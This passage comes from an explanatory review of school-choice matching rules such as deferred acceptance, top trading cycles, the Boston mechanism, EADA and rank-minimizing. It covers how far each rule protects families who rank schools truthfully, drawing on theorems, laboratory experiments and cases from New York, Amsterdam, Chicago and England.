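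For TTC, Gonczarowski and colleagues obtain such a description by changing the usual one slightly. The computer first carries out every trade that does not involve the student, and she then gets her favourite among the schools that still have places. The order of trades makes no difference to the result, so this is the same rule. The economists Thayer Morrill and Alvin Roth have written that with this proof they might have explained TTC to school districts more clearly. (Boston's staff, who had judged DA easier to explain, did not have it in 2005.)

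DA does not allow a similar adjustment. The usual procedure goes down the students' lists, revising a single provisional assignment. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind cannot also show a student her menu along the way without far more bookkeeping, roughly as much as revising a separate assignment for every student. The menu description of DA therefore has to run the process from the schools' side with the student left out, and a parent has to trust that this gives the same answer.

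The experiment compared five explanations. Its 542 participants were Cornell University students and members of an online panel. Each submitted ten lists under DA for money and then answered eighteen questions about whether false lists can help.

| What participants learned | Score on the questions | Truthful lists |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| How DA works, usual description | 56% | 56% |
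| How DA works, menu description | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness, in everyday words | 62% | 53% |
| Menu description without the calculations | 71% | 59% |

The best explanation was the short one that told participants there was a menu but not how the computer worked it out. The full menu description was harder to follow than the usual description and hardly improved anyone's understanding. Behaviour changed less than understanding did. Participants who got more than about three quarters of the questions right mostly told the truth 80 to 100 per cent of the time, while those who scored lower did so about half the time, whether they scored badly or fairly well. An explanation that gives people only a moderate understanding of the rule may therefore have almost no effect on how often they tell the truth.

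### Advice and warnings

A district can tell families what to do, which none of the five explanations did. The Israeli results suggest that this may have limited effect, since some applicants there ranked an unfunded place above the funded one despite repeatedly receiving the right advice. The advice may still have helped some applicants, because those who had not read the list of frequently asked questions were more likely to make this mistake.

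Families who receive correct advice may also receive bad advice. Several sources, including the universities themselves, advise university applicants in New South Wales on how to order their lists. *A field evaluation of a matching mechanism* (2022) describes this advice as often confusing and misleading. Parents applying under a new rule may hear from neighbours whose older children applied under the old one, when it was sensible to list a safe school first.

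Telling people about their own chances can help those who are too pessimistic. In Mexico City, Matteo Bobba and Veronica Frisancho told students how well they were likely to do in the admissions test. Underconfident students then listed more academic schools and were more likely to get into one. Bobba and Frisancho thought the students had learned about their own ability, but Hassidim and colleagues find it more plausible that pessimists had been misreporting their preferences and stopped. Shorrer and Sóvágó similarly suggest that a city that reserves places for disadvantaged children should publicise this, because children who know they have a chance are less likely to leave those schools off their lists.

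Doing this for everybody may do harm, since students in the experiment on confidence became less truthful when they learned that they ranked low. A district could instead tell parents that adding a school they will probably not get cannot hurt their chances at the others. This addresses pessimists' mistake without requiring anyone to know their chances. It would not help a parent who leaves the school out to spare her child disappointment.

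### How these mistakes differ from mistakes under Boston

Under DA, a family can hurt its chances only by departing from its true ranking, whereas under Boston it can also do so by reporting that ranking truthfully. A family that follows the instructions and ranks schools sincerely is therefore safe under DA even if it understands nothing about the rule. The families still at risk are those who think they have to strategise. New Haven seems to have had many families who were willing to strategise but wrong about how the rule worked. If premise 5 fails, the narrower conclusion of the argument for protection, that no child goes to a worse school because her parents submitted the wrong list, is too strong. DA still ensures that parents don't get their child a worse school by being honest.

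There is also reason to expect mistakes to do less harm under DA. A family that leaves out a school it could never have got loses nothing under DA, whereas a family that ranks such a school first under Boston may lose its second choice as well. The available figures are not comparable enough to test this. About 15 per cent of New Haven's applicants made a first choice that gave them a lower chance than their favourite would have, and up to about 2 per cent of applicants in Hungary lost a waiver. The New Haven figure includes mistakes that might have done harm, while the Hungarian figure includes only those that did, and researchers could detect only one kind of mistake in Hungary.

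DA's clearest advantage over Boston is that it makes families easier to advise. Good advice under Boston differs from family to family, but under DA nearly everyone should rank their options in true order of preference, and a school secretary can tell them so. Israel's applicants received this advice in every email. Even so, of the lists that included an unfunded place in a programme with funded ones, about one in five contained a mistake that following the advice would have prevented.

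## What is the protection worth when the other requirements are relaxed?

A district could fix every child's school at birth and ignore families' ranked lists. That rule would be strategy-proof, since no list could change the result. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues make the same point about a pure lottery in their qualified defence of the Boston mechanism. A district could also line families up by wealth and let each one take its favourite among the remaining seats, and the poorest family would be as safe from strategic error as the richest.

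All three rules meet premise 4 of the argument for protection, because a family can never do better than by submitting its true ranking. Yet few people would call these rules fair to unsophisticated families. Officials who defend a strategy-proof rule as fair are therefore also relying on its other properties, which in school choice are usually stability or Pareto efficiency.

| Rule, with strict priorities | Strategy-proof | Always stable | Always Pareto efficient |
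|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment | Yes | No | No |
| Pure lottery | Yes | No | No |
| Queue ordered by wealth | Yes | Only if schools' priorities follow wealth | Yes |
| DA | Yes | Yes | No |
| TTC | Yes | No | Yes |

The wealth queue is Pareto efficient. The first family has its favourite school and will not trade, the second could prefer only the seat the first took, and so on. Requiring efficiency therefore does not protect poor families. Stability protects them only as much as the schools' priorities do, since DA would produce the same assignment as the queue if every school gave priority by wealth.

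### If priorities must count

Jorge Alcalde and Salvador Barberà showed in 1994 that DA is the only rule that is both stable and strategy-proof. The result assumes that priorities are strict and that families may list as many or as few schools as they like.

The proof uses Gale and Shapley's theorem that DA gives each student the best school she can get in any stable assignment. If another stable rule sometimes produces a different assignment, some student must then get a worse school than DA would give her. Suppose she submits a shorter list that stops at her DA school. DA's original assignment is still stable for the new lists, and it gives her a place. Every stable assignment places the same students, because if one placed fewer, some school would have an empty seat that somebody wanted. The other rule must therefore place her too, at a school at least as good as her DA school, since her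 list contains no worse ones. She gains by submitting a false list, so the other rule is manipulable.

With coarse priorities, the district again has some choice, because each way of breaking ties gives a different version of DA. Every version is strategy-proof and respects the official priorities. New York and Amsterdam both found that the choice of tie-breaking rule affects thousands of children.

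### If families may trade priorities

Top trading cycles (TTC) gives up stability to get Pareto efficiency. Che and colleagues compare the two rules in a market with three schools that have one seat each.

| Student | True ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | b, a, c | a | 16, 18, 17 |
| 17 | a, b, c | b | 17, 16, 18 |
| 18 | a, b, c | c | any |

Under DA, student 16 applies to school b, and students 17 and 18 apply to school a, which keeps 18. Student 17 then applies to b and displaces 16, who applies to a and displaces 18. Student 18 applies to b, is rejected, and ends up at c. The final assignment is 16 at a, 17 at b and 18 at c.

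Under DA, students 16 and 17 each hold the seat the other wants. TTC lets them trade, because 16 points to b, b points to 17, 17 points to a, and a points to 16. Both get their first choices, and student 18 again gets c. But student 18 now has justified envy, since she prefers a and has higher priority there than student 17. No stable assignment is efficient in this market, because DA's assignment is the best stable one for every student and the trade improves on it.

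Both rules protect truthful ranking equally well. Student 18 could only have got c under either rule, whatever list she submitted. Under TTC she loses the assurance that whoever took a had higher priority there. In other markets a student can also lose a seat she would get under DA. In the small market of the first section, student 1 gets school a under DA, but under TTC it goes to student 3, who has lower priority there, and student 1 gets her last choice.

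How much this matters depends on what the priorities are for. Boston's officials minded trades in sibling priority much more than trades in neighbourhood priority. If a city gives poor children priority at good schools, those children can still use it under TTC, either to take a seat or to trade for one. But TTC may give a seat to an applicant whom the city ranked below another child who wanted it.

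Among efficient rules, TTC takes some account of priorities. A student who has top priority at her favourite school gets a seat there, and nobody can have justified envy of her. Che and colleagues report a theorem that when every school has one seat, no other efficient and strategy-proof rule removes some of TTC's cases of justified envy without creating others. This advantage shrinks in large markets. When researchers draw preferences and priorities at random, nearly all students get their seats through longer trades, and a student who trades her way into a school need not have high priority there. As the market grows, envy becomes about as likely to be justified under TTC as under a queue in random order, which ignores priorities.

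### No strategy-proof rule improves on DA for everyone

In the market above, TTC helps two students and hurts nobody, but in other markets it leaves some students worse off than DA does. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, proved that no strategy-proof rule always does at least as well as DA for every student and sometimes does better.

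The same three students show why. Suppose a rule improves on DA by letting students 16 and 17 swap. If student 16's true ranking is instead b, c, a, DA still rejects her from b, but she then applies to c, which is empty. Student 17 gets b, and student 18 keeps a, her first choice. No change could now help 16 or 17 without hurting someone, so a rule that never does worse than DA must keep this assignment, and student 16 gets c. If she submits b, a, c, however, the rule gives her b. She gains by falsely ranking a above c, because her priority at a gets her a seat that she can trade for b.

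The general proof starts with any student who does better under the supposed rule than under DA, and changes her list to include only the school that the rule gave her. Because DA is strategy-proof, the new list cannot get her that school under DA, so DA leaves her without a place. A rule that improves on DA places exactly the same students as DA does, so it also leaves her without a place. But if that school really were the only one she wanted, she could get it under the rule by submitting her original list, so the rule is manipulable.

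Onur Kesten had already shown that, with strict priorities, no strategy-proof and Pareto efficient rule improves on DA. The 2009 theorem does not require the new rule to be efficient, and it covers priorities set by lottery. Kesten's 2010 paper also gives an example in which DA assigns every student to her worst or second-worst school.

A district that wants to improve on DA must therefore choose between a strategy-proof rule that leaves some students worse off and a rule that families might manipulate. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) and the rank-minimizing mechanism (RM) are both of the second kind.

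### Ties and lotteries

The conflict is sharper when a lottery breaks ties in priority between children, because DA can then prevent even a swap that violates no official priority. Economists call a stable assignment constrained efficient if no other stable assignment would help one student without hurting another. DA always meets this standard when priorities are strict, but no strategy-proof rule can always meet it when there are ties.

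Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Lotteries in School Choice*, show this with an example from Erdil and Ergin.

| Student | True ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | y, z, x | x | 19, 20, 21 |
| 20 | y, z, x | y | 21, then 19 and 20 tied |
| 21 | x, y, z | z | 21, 20, 19 |

There are two constrained efficient assignments. Student 21 gets x in both, and either 19 or 20 gets y while the other gets z. Suppose the rule gives y to student 20. Student 19 can submit y, x, z instead of her true ranking. Under that list, sending her to z would give her justified envy of student 21 at x, so the only constrained efficient assignment left gives her y. Student 20 can do the same if the rule gives y to student 19.

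Drawing lots between the two assignments does not help. At least one of the two students would then not be certain of getting y, and she could make it certain by submitting the false list. Aziz and colleagues conclude that no lottery rule can be both strategy-proof and stable while always giving students chances that no stable alternative could improve.

DA remains strategy-proof here because it sometimes leaves a bad result in place. If student 19 lies and loses the lottery at y, she takes x from student 21, who takes y from student 20. Student 19 is then stuck at x, her true last choice. She and student 21 would like to swap, and the swap would violate no official priority, but DA does not allow it. The risk of being stuck at x makes the lie unattractive.

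Aziz and colleagues also show what a district could gain by linking its lotteries. Suppose there are four students and two popular schools, and each popular school is the first choice of two students. Each student shares a second choice with one of the students who prefers the other popular school. Under DA with one random order, every student has a 1/2 chance of getting her first choice, 3/8 of getting her second and 1/8 of getting her third. The district could instead link the lotteries so that exactly one of the two students who share a second choice gets her first choice, which would leave the second choice free for the other. Nobody would then get her third choice. In some simulations with kindergarten applications from Harku in Estonia, the share of children helped by linked lotteries was six times the share helped by Erdil and Ergin's method of making stable swaps after the draw. By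 the theorem above, a district that always made such improvements would have to give up strategy-proofness.

### Schools with quotas

So far a school's only limit has been its number of seats. Many districts add quotas, such as a cap on pupils from outside the neighbourhood. Ehlers and Yenmez (2026) study such limits in *Priority Blockers*, mainly with refugee resettlement in mind. When a school works down its priority order and reaches an applicant who does not fit within its limits, it can stop there, or skip her and admit someone lower down who fits. Stopping respects every priority but can leave usable seats empty. Skipping fills more seats, and they prove that it leaves no student worse off than she would be in any acceptable assignment without justified envy.

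Whether families can still safely tell the truth depends on how the quotas are structured. If schools stop, the rule is guaranteed to be strategy-proof under every priority order only when the sole limit is on the total number of seats. Skipping is safe in more cases, including nested quotas, such as a school with 100 seats, of which at most 40 can go to children from outside the neighbourhood and at most 10 of those 40 to children from outside the city.

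Overlapping quotas can break the guarantee. Suppose a school takes at most one girl and at most one child from outside the neighbourhood. The possible applicants, in order of priority, are Ann, a local girl; Beth, a girl from outside; and Carl, a boy from outside. If only Beth and Carl apply, the school takes Beth and rejects Carl as a second child from outside. If Ann applies too, the school takes Ann, rejects Beth as a second girl, and takes Carl.

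Carl therefore wants Ann to apply to the quota school. Suppose her first choice is another school with one seat, where Carl has higher priority. He does not want to go there, but he can add it to the end of his list. After the quota school turns him down, he applies to the other school and displaces Ann. She then applies to the quota school, which keeps earlier applications on file and now admits Carl. A family would need to understand the rule very well to find this trick, so a district that uses overlapping quotas to help disadvantaged children could reward the most sophisticated parents instead.

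Ehlers and Yenmez identify two conditions that rule out such cases. Extra applicants must never lead a school to admit a child it would otherwise reject, or to admit fewer children overall. If both conditions hold at every school, skipping is strategy-proof and no other strategy-proof rule improves on it, much as with DA. If either fails at one school, adding a one-seat school can create a market where families can manipulate skipping and no strategy-proof rule does at least as well for everyone.

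### What strategy-proofness cost in New York

The theorems do not show how many children could do better under a manipulable rule. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth helped New York redesign its high-school match in 2003–04. Some of the city's schools rank applicants themselves, and under the old system such schools hid seats to fill them later with students they preferred. The designers therefore wanted a stable rule and chose deferred acceptance (DA).

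Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues used the lists of nearly 79,000 eighth-graders from 2006–07 to estimate what better assignments would have looked like.

| Assignment | First choice | No place | Students who improve on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, one lottery number per student | 32,105 | 5,613 | – |
| Constrained efficient stable assignment | 32,702 | 5,613 | 1,488 |
| Pareto efficient assignment | 34,708 | 5,613 | 4,297 |

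In the first step, 1.9 per cent of students move to a school they like better, without hurting anybody or violating any official priority. In the second, 5.5 per cent gain, but the assignment is no longer stable. About 34,900 students, or 44 per cent of the total, would then prefer a school that had admitted someone it ranked below them, which is eight students for every one who gains. Most of these cases involve programmes that rank their own applicants and might have tried to enrol the rejected student after all.

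The economists call the first gain the cost of strategy-proofness and the second the cost of stability. But a district that gave up stability and kept strategy-proofness could not count on the second gain either, because the economists proved that no strategy-proof rule helps some students compared with DA and never hurts others. TTC would also leave some students worse off than under DA.

Both estimates assume that families would submit the same lists even under a rule that gave them a reason to change them, so they are better read as estimates of what the city could achieve if families stayed truthful. In Boston, the same economists found that relaxing the requirements would bring negligible gains. One likely reason is that Boston's children often have priority at the schools they want, which leaves few seats to trade.

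New York's officials thought it fairer to give each student a new lottery number at every school. The economists ran both versions on the real lists, then persuaded the officials to give each student a single number. In the 2006–07 data, a single number gives about 2,250 more students their first choice, though it leaves slightly more without a place. Both versions are strategy-proof, so the city got these extra first choices without giving up any protection.

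### Amsterdam's forbidden swaps

Amsterdam used a separate lottery for each school when it first ran DA in June 2015. Of 7,510 pupils, 1,949 missed their first choice. Gautier and colleagues calculated that 739 of these could have moved up their lists by swapping places, 614 of them to their first choice. Parents discovered that two children in the same class could each hold the place the other wanted, and that the city would not let them swap.

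OSVO (2015), the organisation behind the city's secondary-school admissions, called the parents' request understandable but refused it because swaps would ignore the children on the waiting lists and could let the strongest prevail. Some parents went to court, but the judge ruled against them, partly because swaps would harm children who were higher on the waiting lists and partly because allowing them would make the system unusable in later years. *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam*, a position paper that argued for adjusting the system, accepts that the judge understood the problem well.

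Gautier and colleagues explain the second of the judge's reasons with three pupils and three schools of one place each.

| Pupil | True ranking | School | Lottery order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henk | A, B, C | A | Kees, Piet, Henk |
| Piet | A, C, B | B | Piet, Henk, Kees |
| Kees | B, A, C | C | Henk, Kees, Piet |

DA sends Kees to A, Henk to B and Piet to C. Henk and Kees would both get their first choice if they swapped, although Piet also wanted A and had a better number there than Henk. If Piet knows that the city will arrange swaps, he can list B second, even though he likes it least. He then wins B from Henk and exchanges it with Kees for a place at A. He could not have traded C, because nobody else wanted it.

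If the city had allowed swaps, families would have had a reason to list popular schools next. They would have needed to know which schools were popular, and the city could no longer have told them that ranking schools in their true order of preference was best. The families with the best information would have gained, as they had in Boston.

The 739 children were almost a tenth of all applicants, but most of this loss came from the separate lotteries rather than from protecting truthful families. With a single lottery number and no priorities, DA amounts to letting pupils choose in turn, so nobody wants to swap with a pupil who chose later. With a single lottery in Amsterdam, useful swaps would remain only where a child had used a priority to get into a school that was not her first choice.

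| Simulated result in Amsterdam | Separate lotteries | Single lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| One of top five choices | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Random placement | 0.9% | 1.6% |

In November 2015, after pressure from the city council, OSVO agreed to keep DA but use a single lottery, according to *Amsterdam school choice* (2015). More children would get their first choice, but a child with a bad lottery number would now have it at every school. The change affected which children were unlucky, but families were still advised to rank schools truthfully.

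### How much better could a rule do if everyone told the truth?

The New York estimates cover improvements on DA that hurt nobody. A district might accept leaving some students worse off if students did much better on average. Ortega and Klein (2023), in *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, compare DA and TTC with RM, which ignores priorities and assigns students to schools so that the average rank is as good as possible. The first three rows of the table describe large random markets with *n* students and *n* one-seat schools. The rest use the lists of 10,131 students in Budapest.

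| Result | RM | TTC | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | At most 2 | About log *n* | About log *n* |
| Rank for the worst-placed student | About log₂ *n* | More than *n*/2 | About (log *n*)² |
| Students with justified envy | 33% | 39% | None |
| Budapest, average rank | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Budapest, worst rank | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Budapest, students with justified envy | 46% | 45% | None |

With 1,000 students, these formulas imply that the average student gets about her seventh choice under DA and TTC, and her second or better under RM. The worst-placed student gets roughly her 10th choice under RM, her 48th under DA, and a school in the bottom half of her list under TTC. RM does so well because, in a large random market, about half the students get their first choice, a quarter their second, an eighth their third, and so on, for an average of two. When two students compete for a seat,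 RM can give it to the one whose next choice is much worse, while DA gives it to the one with higher priority.

The gap is much smaller in Budapest, where the average student moves up by about half a place on her list. Even there, RM makes a large difference to the worst-placed student and leaves about 145 fewer students without a school than DA does.

Ortega and Klein assume that RM receives truthful lists, although it is not strategy-proof. They call the result an ideal that may be out of reach. To test the assumption, they had 20 to 80 per cent of the students who could gain from a false list submit one. The average rank hardly changed, because the students who lied gained about as much as others lost, usually one or two places.

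That is reassuring about the average, but protection concerns who gets which school. Truthful families can lose places at better schools to strategic ones even if the average stays the same, which was the complaint against Boston's rule. The simulations do not separate the two groups' losses, so they cannot show how much truthful families would lose to strategic ones.

Ortega and Klein think RM is most promising where schools' priorities are only lottery numbers, as in Amsterdam, since ignoring a lottery number deprives no child of a claim based on her siblings, address or marks. They do not argue that districts should abandon strategy-proofness. A district using RM would still have to tell parents that their true ranking might not be the best list to submit.

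## Do weaker forms of strategy-proofness still protect?

Most cities that have reformed their admissions still could not honestly tell parents that listing schools in their true order of preference is always best. In *Comparing school choice and college admissions mechanisms by their strategic accessibility*, Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2021) examined reforms in the United States, England, Ghana, China and Taiwan, where people had often complained that families gamed the old system. Only Boston adopted a strategy-proof rule, while the other places replaced one manipulable rule with another.

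How much a rule that meets only a weaker form of strategy-proofness protects families depends on who can still gain from a false list and how much those gains harm the families who tell the truth.

### When the list is too short

DA is strategy-proof only if families may list as many schools as they like. Suppose four students apply to four schools with one seat each. All the schools rank students by the same exam, in which student 22 came first, 23 second, 24 third and 25 last, and all four students prefer p, then q, then r, then s. If every student lists all four schools, DA assigns 22 to p, 23 to q, 24 to r and 25 to s.

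Now suppose the form has room for only two schools. If everyone tells the truth, all four students list p and q. Students 22 and 23 get in, the other two get nothing, and r and s stay empty. Student 24 would have got r by listing it. If student 25 alone realises that r is worth listing, she lists it and gets in, although student 24 also wanted r and scored higher.

*Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) explains that when families can list only a limited number of schools, no list is best regardless of what others submit, but some lists are never worth submitting. Guillaume Haeringer and Flip Klijn showed in 2009 that a family can still safely rank the schools it lists in its true order of preference. But it has to decide strategically which schools to leave out, and for that it needs to know its chances of admission.

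Even a long list can be too short to include every school a student would accept. New York allows 12 choices, and about a quarter of students use all 12. Bonkoungou and Nesterov (2024), in *When Do Reforms Meet Fairness Concerns in School Admissions?*, infer that around a fifth of the city's students could not list every school they would have accepted.

### Chicago and England

In 2013 Pathak and Sönmez proposed a way to compare manipulable rules. They call one rule less manipulable than another if, whenever someone could gain under the first by submitting a false list while everyone else tells the truth, someone could also do so under the second, but not the other way round. Universal truth-telling is then an equilibrium in more cases under the less manipulable rule, as Decerf and Woitrin (2022) put it in *Criteria to compare mechanisms that partially satisfy a property*. Pathak and Sönmez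 used this comparison to explain why Chicago and England had changed their rules without making them strategy-proof.

Chicago's selective high schools rank applicants by a single composite score, so DA there amounts to letting students choose in order of score. The city still let applicants list only four schools when it dropped the Boston mechanism in 2009, and raised the limit to six in 2010. Bonkoungou and Nesterov illustrate the effect with a simplified Chicago, in which each school has 400 seats and everyone prefers the five elite schools to the rest.

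| Rule | Students who can never gain from a false list |
|---|---|
| Boston, four schools | Top 400 |
| DA, four schools | Top 1,600 |
| DA, six schools | Top 2,400 |

Under DA with four schools, a student in the top 1,600 is guaranteed a seat because the schools she lists have 1,600 seats and fewer than 1,600 students rank ahead of her. With six places, a truthful list also has room for all five elite schools. If a student is rejected by all five, their seats went to students with higher scores, and no other list would have got her into any of them.

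The remaining risk falls on students with lower scores. A sincere student ranked 3,000th uses five of her six choices on elite schools she cannot get into, which leaves one for everything else. A sophisticated student with the same score can use all six on schools she could get into. Chicago's reform therefore helped high scorers, whose rejections had prompted it, more than it helped lower-scoring students with nobody to advise them.

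Pathak and Sönmez's comparison does not detect the 2009 improvement in this simplified Chicago. If every student truthfully lists four elite schools, seats at other schools stay empty, and some student could have gained by listing a school with empty seats. Both the old and new rules are therefore always manipulable. Bonkoungou and Nesterov instead identify, for each student, the schools she could never get into through a profitable false list. Every reform they studied enlarged this set for some students and reduced it for none.

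They also found a counterexample to part of the earlier result on England. The ban on first preference first made the rule less manipulable in Pathak and Sönmez's sense where every school had used it. That conclusion can fail where only some schools had used it and lists were short.

### Who can manipulate, and who is wronged

A student who could gain from a false list is not necessarily one whom the rule treats unfairly. Bonkoungou and Nesterov's 2024 paper compares the two groups when everyone is truthful. In the paper, a student is treated unfairly if she has justified envy or prefers a school with an empty seat to her assignment.

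Under the Boston mechanism with a limited list, every wronged student could have got a better school by ranking it first. Under DA with a limited list, every student who could gain from a false list is wronged, but some wronged students could not gain from any false list. If such a student adds the school she left off her list, her application may set off a chain of rejections that ends with her losing the seat there.

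Lengthening the list under DA never increases the number of wronged students. Chicago, Ghana, Newcastle and Surrey all made this change. But replacing Boston with DA while keeping the same short list can increase the number. In one example with seven students, one is wronged under Boston and two under DA.

These results assume that every student is honest, so Bonkoungou and Nesterov also consider a mix of sincere and sophisticated students, as Pathak and Sönmez did in 2008. If all schools share one priority order, DA with a limited list has only one equilibrium outcome, which is the assignment that would result if the limit applied only to the sincere students. Sophisticated students avoid being harmed by the limit by listing the school they can get, as student 25 did, so every wronged student is sincere. A longer list still never increases the number of wronged students.

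Other partial repairs also leave the incentive in place. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) considers letting students appeal after the Boston mechanism has run. In its example, a student misses her second choice but could have got it by ranking it first. The right to appeal removes her incentive to do so, but it does not make Boston strategy-proof in general. A district might also try a milder version of Boston that gives students a small priority bonus for ranking a school higher. *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice* (2026) proves that if such a rule respects the adjusted priorities and is strategy-proof, it always gives the same assignment as ordinary DA, so the bonus has no effect.

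### How EADA works, and how a student could game it

A city can remove its limit on list length, but efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) is manipulable even with full lists, as is any rule that improves on deferred acceptance for some students and never hurts others. Onur Kesten, who proposed EADA in 2010, wanted to ask students in advance whether they would waive a priority when doing so could not hurt them. If all students agree, a simpler version of EADA gives the same result.

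1. Run DA on the submitted lists.
2. Find the schools that rejected nobody. Make their assignments final, and remove those schools and their students.
3. Repeat with the remaining students and schools until everyone has a final place.

If a school rejected nobody, no student placed elsewhere would prefer a seat there, so its students have nothing to trade. But their applications to other schools may have kept two other students from getting each other's seats. Removing the students who have nothing to trade makes those exchanges possible.

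In the previous section, student 16 could falsely rank a above c to exploit a rule that improves on DA. The same market, with one seat at each school, shows how this manipulation works under EADA.

| Student | True ranking | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | b, c, a | a | 16, 18, 17 |
| 17 | a, b, c | b | 17, 16, 18 |
| 18 | a, b, c | c | any |

The next table follows EADA with her true list and with the false one.

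| Step | 16 submits b, c, a | 16 submits b, a, c |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 16 at c, 17 at b, 18 at a | 16 at a, 17 at b, 18 at c |
| School that rejected nobody | c, so 16 stays there | c, so 18 stays there |
| DA with the other two | 17 at b, 18 at a | 16 at b, 17 at a |

The lie moves student 16 from her second choice to her first. Student 18, who told the truth, falls from her first choice to her last. Under DA, the same lie would have left student 16 at a, the school she likes least, so she would have had no reason to tell it.

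The lie is risky even under EADA. If student 17 wants b most, she keeps it, and student 16 is stuck at a. *Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026), which proposes two other rules that improve on DA, describes successful manipulation of this kind, in which a student moves up a school that others want but she does not, in order to trade it. Under both rules, a student cannot gain by moving a school to the top of her list if she likes it at least as much as the one she would get by reporting truthfully. That rules out the usual trick under Boston, where parents put a good but less popular school first.

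The same false list works under the rank-minimizing mechanism (RM). With the true lists, four assignments tie for the best average rank. If a lottery chooses among them, student 16 has an equal chance of b and c. When she moves a into second place, only two assignments tie, and she gets b in both. The others each keep an even chance of a, but the one who misses it now always gets c, her last choice, whereas before she had some chance of b.

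Here too, whether the lie helps depends on what the other students want. If student 17 ranks b, c, a and student 18 ranks c, b, a, student 16 is certain to get a if she lies, while the truth would have given her an even chance of b.

### Three weaker standards

Economists have proposed several standards that are weaker than strategy-proofness but still rule out some manipulation. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish (2019) call a rule strategy-proof in the large if the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. They assume that a participant knows how likely the others are to submit each possible list, but not which ones they will submit. The property must hold for any distribution that gives every list some chance.

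The Boston mechanism fails because a school with twice as many first choices as seats fills up in round 1, however large the city is. RM fails too. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of each student in the table and 1,000 seats at each school. A student with student 16's preferences still has an even chance of b or c if she ranks truthfully, but she is certain to get b if she alone moves a to second place. Ranking truthfully is optimal under RM in some special cases, such as when all rankings are equally likely, but in real cities some schools are more popular than others.

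A rule that meets this standard comes close to fully protecting sincere families. They lose very little by not looking for a better list, provided the district is large enough and families do not know much about each other's plans.

Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, count a profitable lie as obvious if its worst possible result is better than the worst from telling the truth, or if its best possible result is better than the best from telling the truth. Someone could recognise such a lie from the results each list can bring, without working out how other people's lists produce them. Ruling out only these lies is a much weaker standard than Li's obvious strategy-proofness, which compares the worst result of the truth with the best result of the lie.

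Boston is obviously manipulable. In the small market of the first section, student 3 likes a best but has top priority at b. She is certain to get b if she ranks it first, but may end up at c if she tells the truth. EADA is not obviously manipulable. Student 16's best possible result is b with either of her two lists, and the false list can leave her at a, so its worst result is no better than that of the true list.

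Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, proves that the rank-minimizing mechanism (RM) is also not obviously manipulable. A revised version of the paper limits this result to versions of RM that could select any of the rank-minimizing assignments. For other versions, whether the result holds depends on how the district chooses among those assignments.

This standard protects sincere families much less than its name suggests, because it ignores how likely each result is. A lie that raises a student's chance of her favourite school from 1 to 99 per cent can count as non-obvious if it leaves the best and worst cases unchanged. Troyan and Morrill had in mind a neighbourhood parent group that does not understand the rule but tracks past lists and results. Such a group would also notice how often each list succeeded. Boston's West Zone parents used the previous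 year's numbers in this way.

Tasnim, Weesie and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Manipulation of Preferences in the Rank Minimization Mechanism*, tested a simple strategy for RM that needs only such numbers. A student ranks one or more favourites truthfully, then fills the rest of her list with popular schools, most popular first. This makes denying her a favourite appear to worsen the average rank that RM tries to minimize. They simulated markets of 2,000 participants and used the lists of 7,500 students in Amsterdam. The strategy was risky, particularly for students holding out for their first choice, but strategic students always had a better average rank than truthful ones. A rule can evidently pass Troyan and Morrill's test and still favour people who game it.

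The third standard is regret-free truth-telling, which Marcelo Fernandez introduced in 2020. A truthful student has regret if, after seeing the result, she can identify another list that would have done at least as well in every case consistent with it, and better in some. Under Boston, student 1 has regret when she sees that a, her second choice, admitted someone with lower priority, because ranking a first would certainly have got her in.

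Yiqiu Chen and Markus Möller proved in 2023 that EADA avoids such regret. When student 16 tells the truth, she sees herself at c, student 17 at b and student 18 at a. She would see the same result whether student 17 liked a or b best. The lie would have helped in the first case and hurt in the second, and she cannot know from the result which case she was in. But student 17's parents might tell her. Members of the West Zone group told each other which schools they planned to rank first, and a family with such information could try the lie with much more confidence.

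Under the last two standards, a lie is judged by what the student telling it can see or work out, not by what it does to anyone else. Strategy-proofness protects truthful families partly by giving their neighbours no reason to lie, so student 18 is safer under DA than under EADA even though she tells the truth under both.

### Parents in a laboratory

Families might tell the truth under a mechanism that isn't strategy-proof if it is hard enough to see how to manipulate it. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) tested this in *Experimental School Choice with Parents* with 324 parents from the Colchester area in England, 108 each under DA, EADA and RM. Another 216 participants were students, all under DA. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. A parent earned £55 for a place at her top school, £40 for her second and so on down to £2 for her last.

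Each parent saw how many seats every school had, how many people had higher priority there, and how many liked it best. She then ranked all seven schools once. The instructions explained the rule with a worked example but did not advise anyone to tell the truth. 88 per cent of participants passed a quiz on the rule in time.

| Result for parents | DA | EADA | RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted the true ranking | 26% | 29% | 23% |
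| Got a worse school by lying | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Got a better school by lying | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Average rank if all had been truthful | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Average rank with the lists submitted | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Average rank of the worst-placed person | 6.80 | 6.94 | 5.86 |
| Had justified envy | 14% | 29% | 51% |
| Pareto efficient assignments | 0% | 3% | 8% |

The differences in truth-telling are small enough to be due to chance, but the false lists had different effects. Under DA, about four in five false lists made no difference to the parent who submitted them, and none could have helped her. Under RM, most changed the result. Parents who lost by lying fell 2.4 places on average, and the few who gained moved up by just over one.

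Nobody gained by misreporting under EADA either. A parent in one of the market's 18 positions could have got their second choice instead of their third by swapping the first and second schools on their list and also swapping the third and fourth. None of the six parents in that position found this manipulation.

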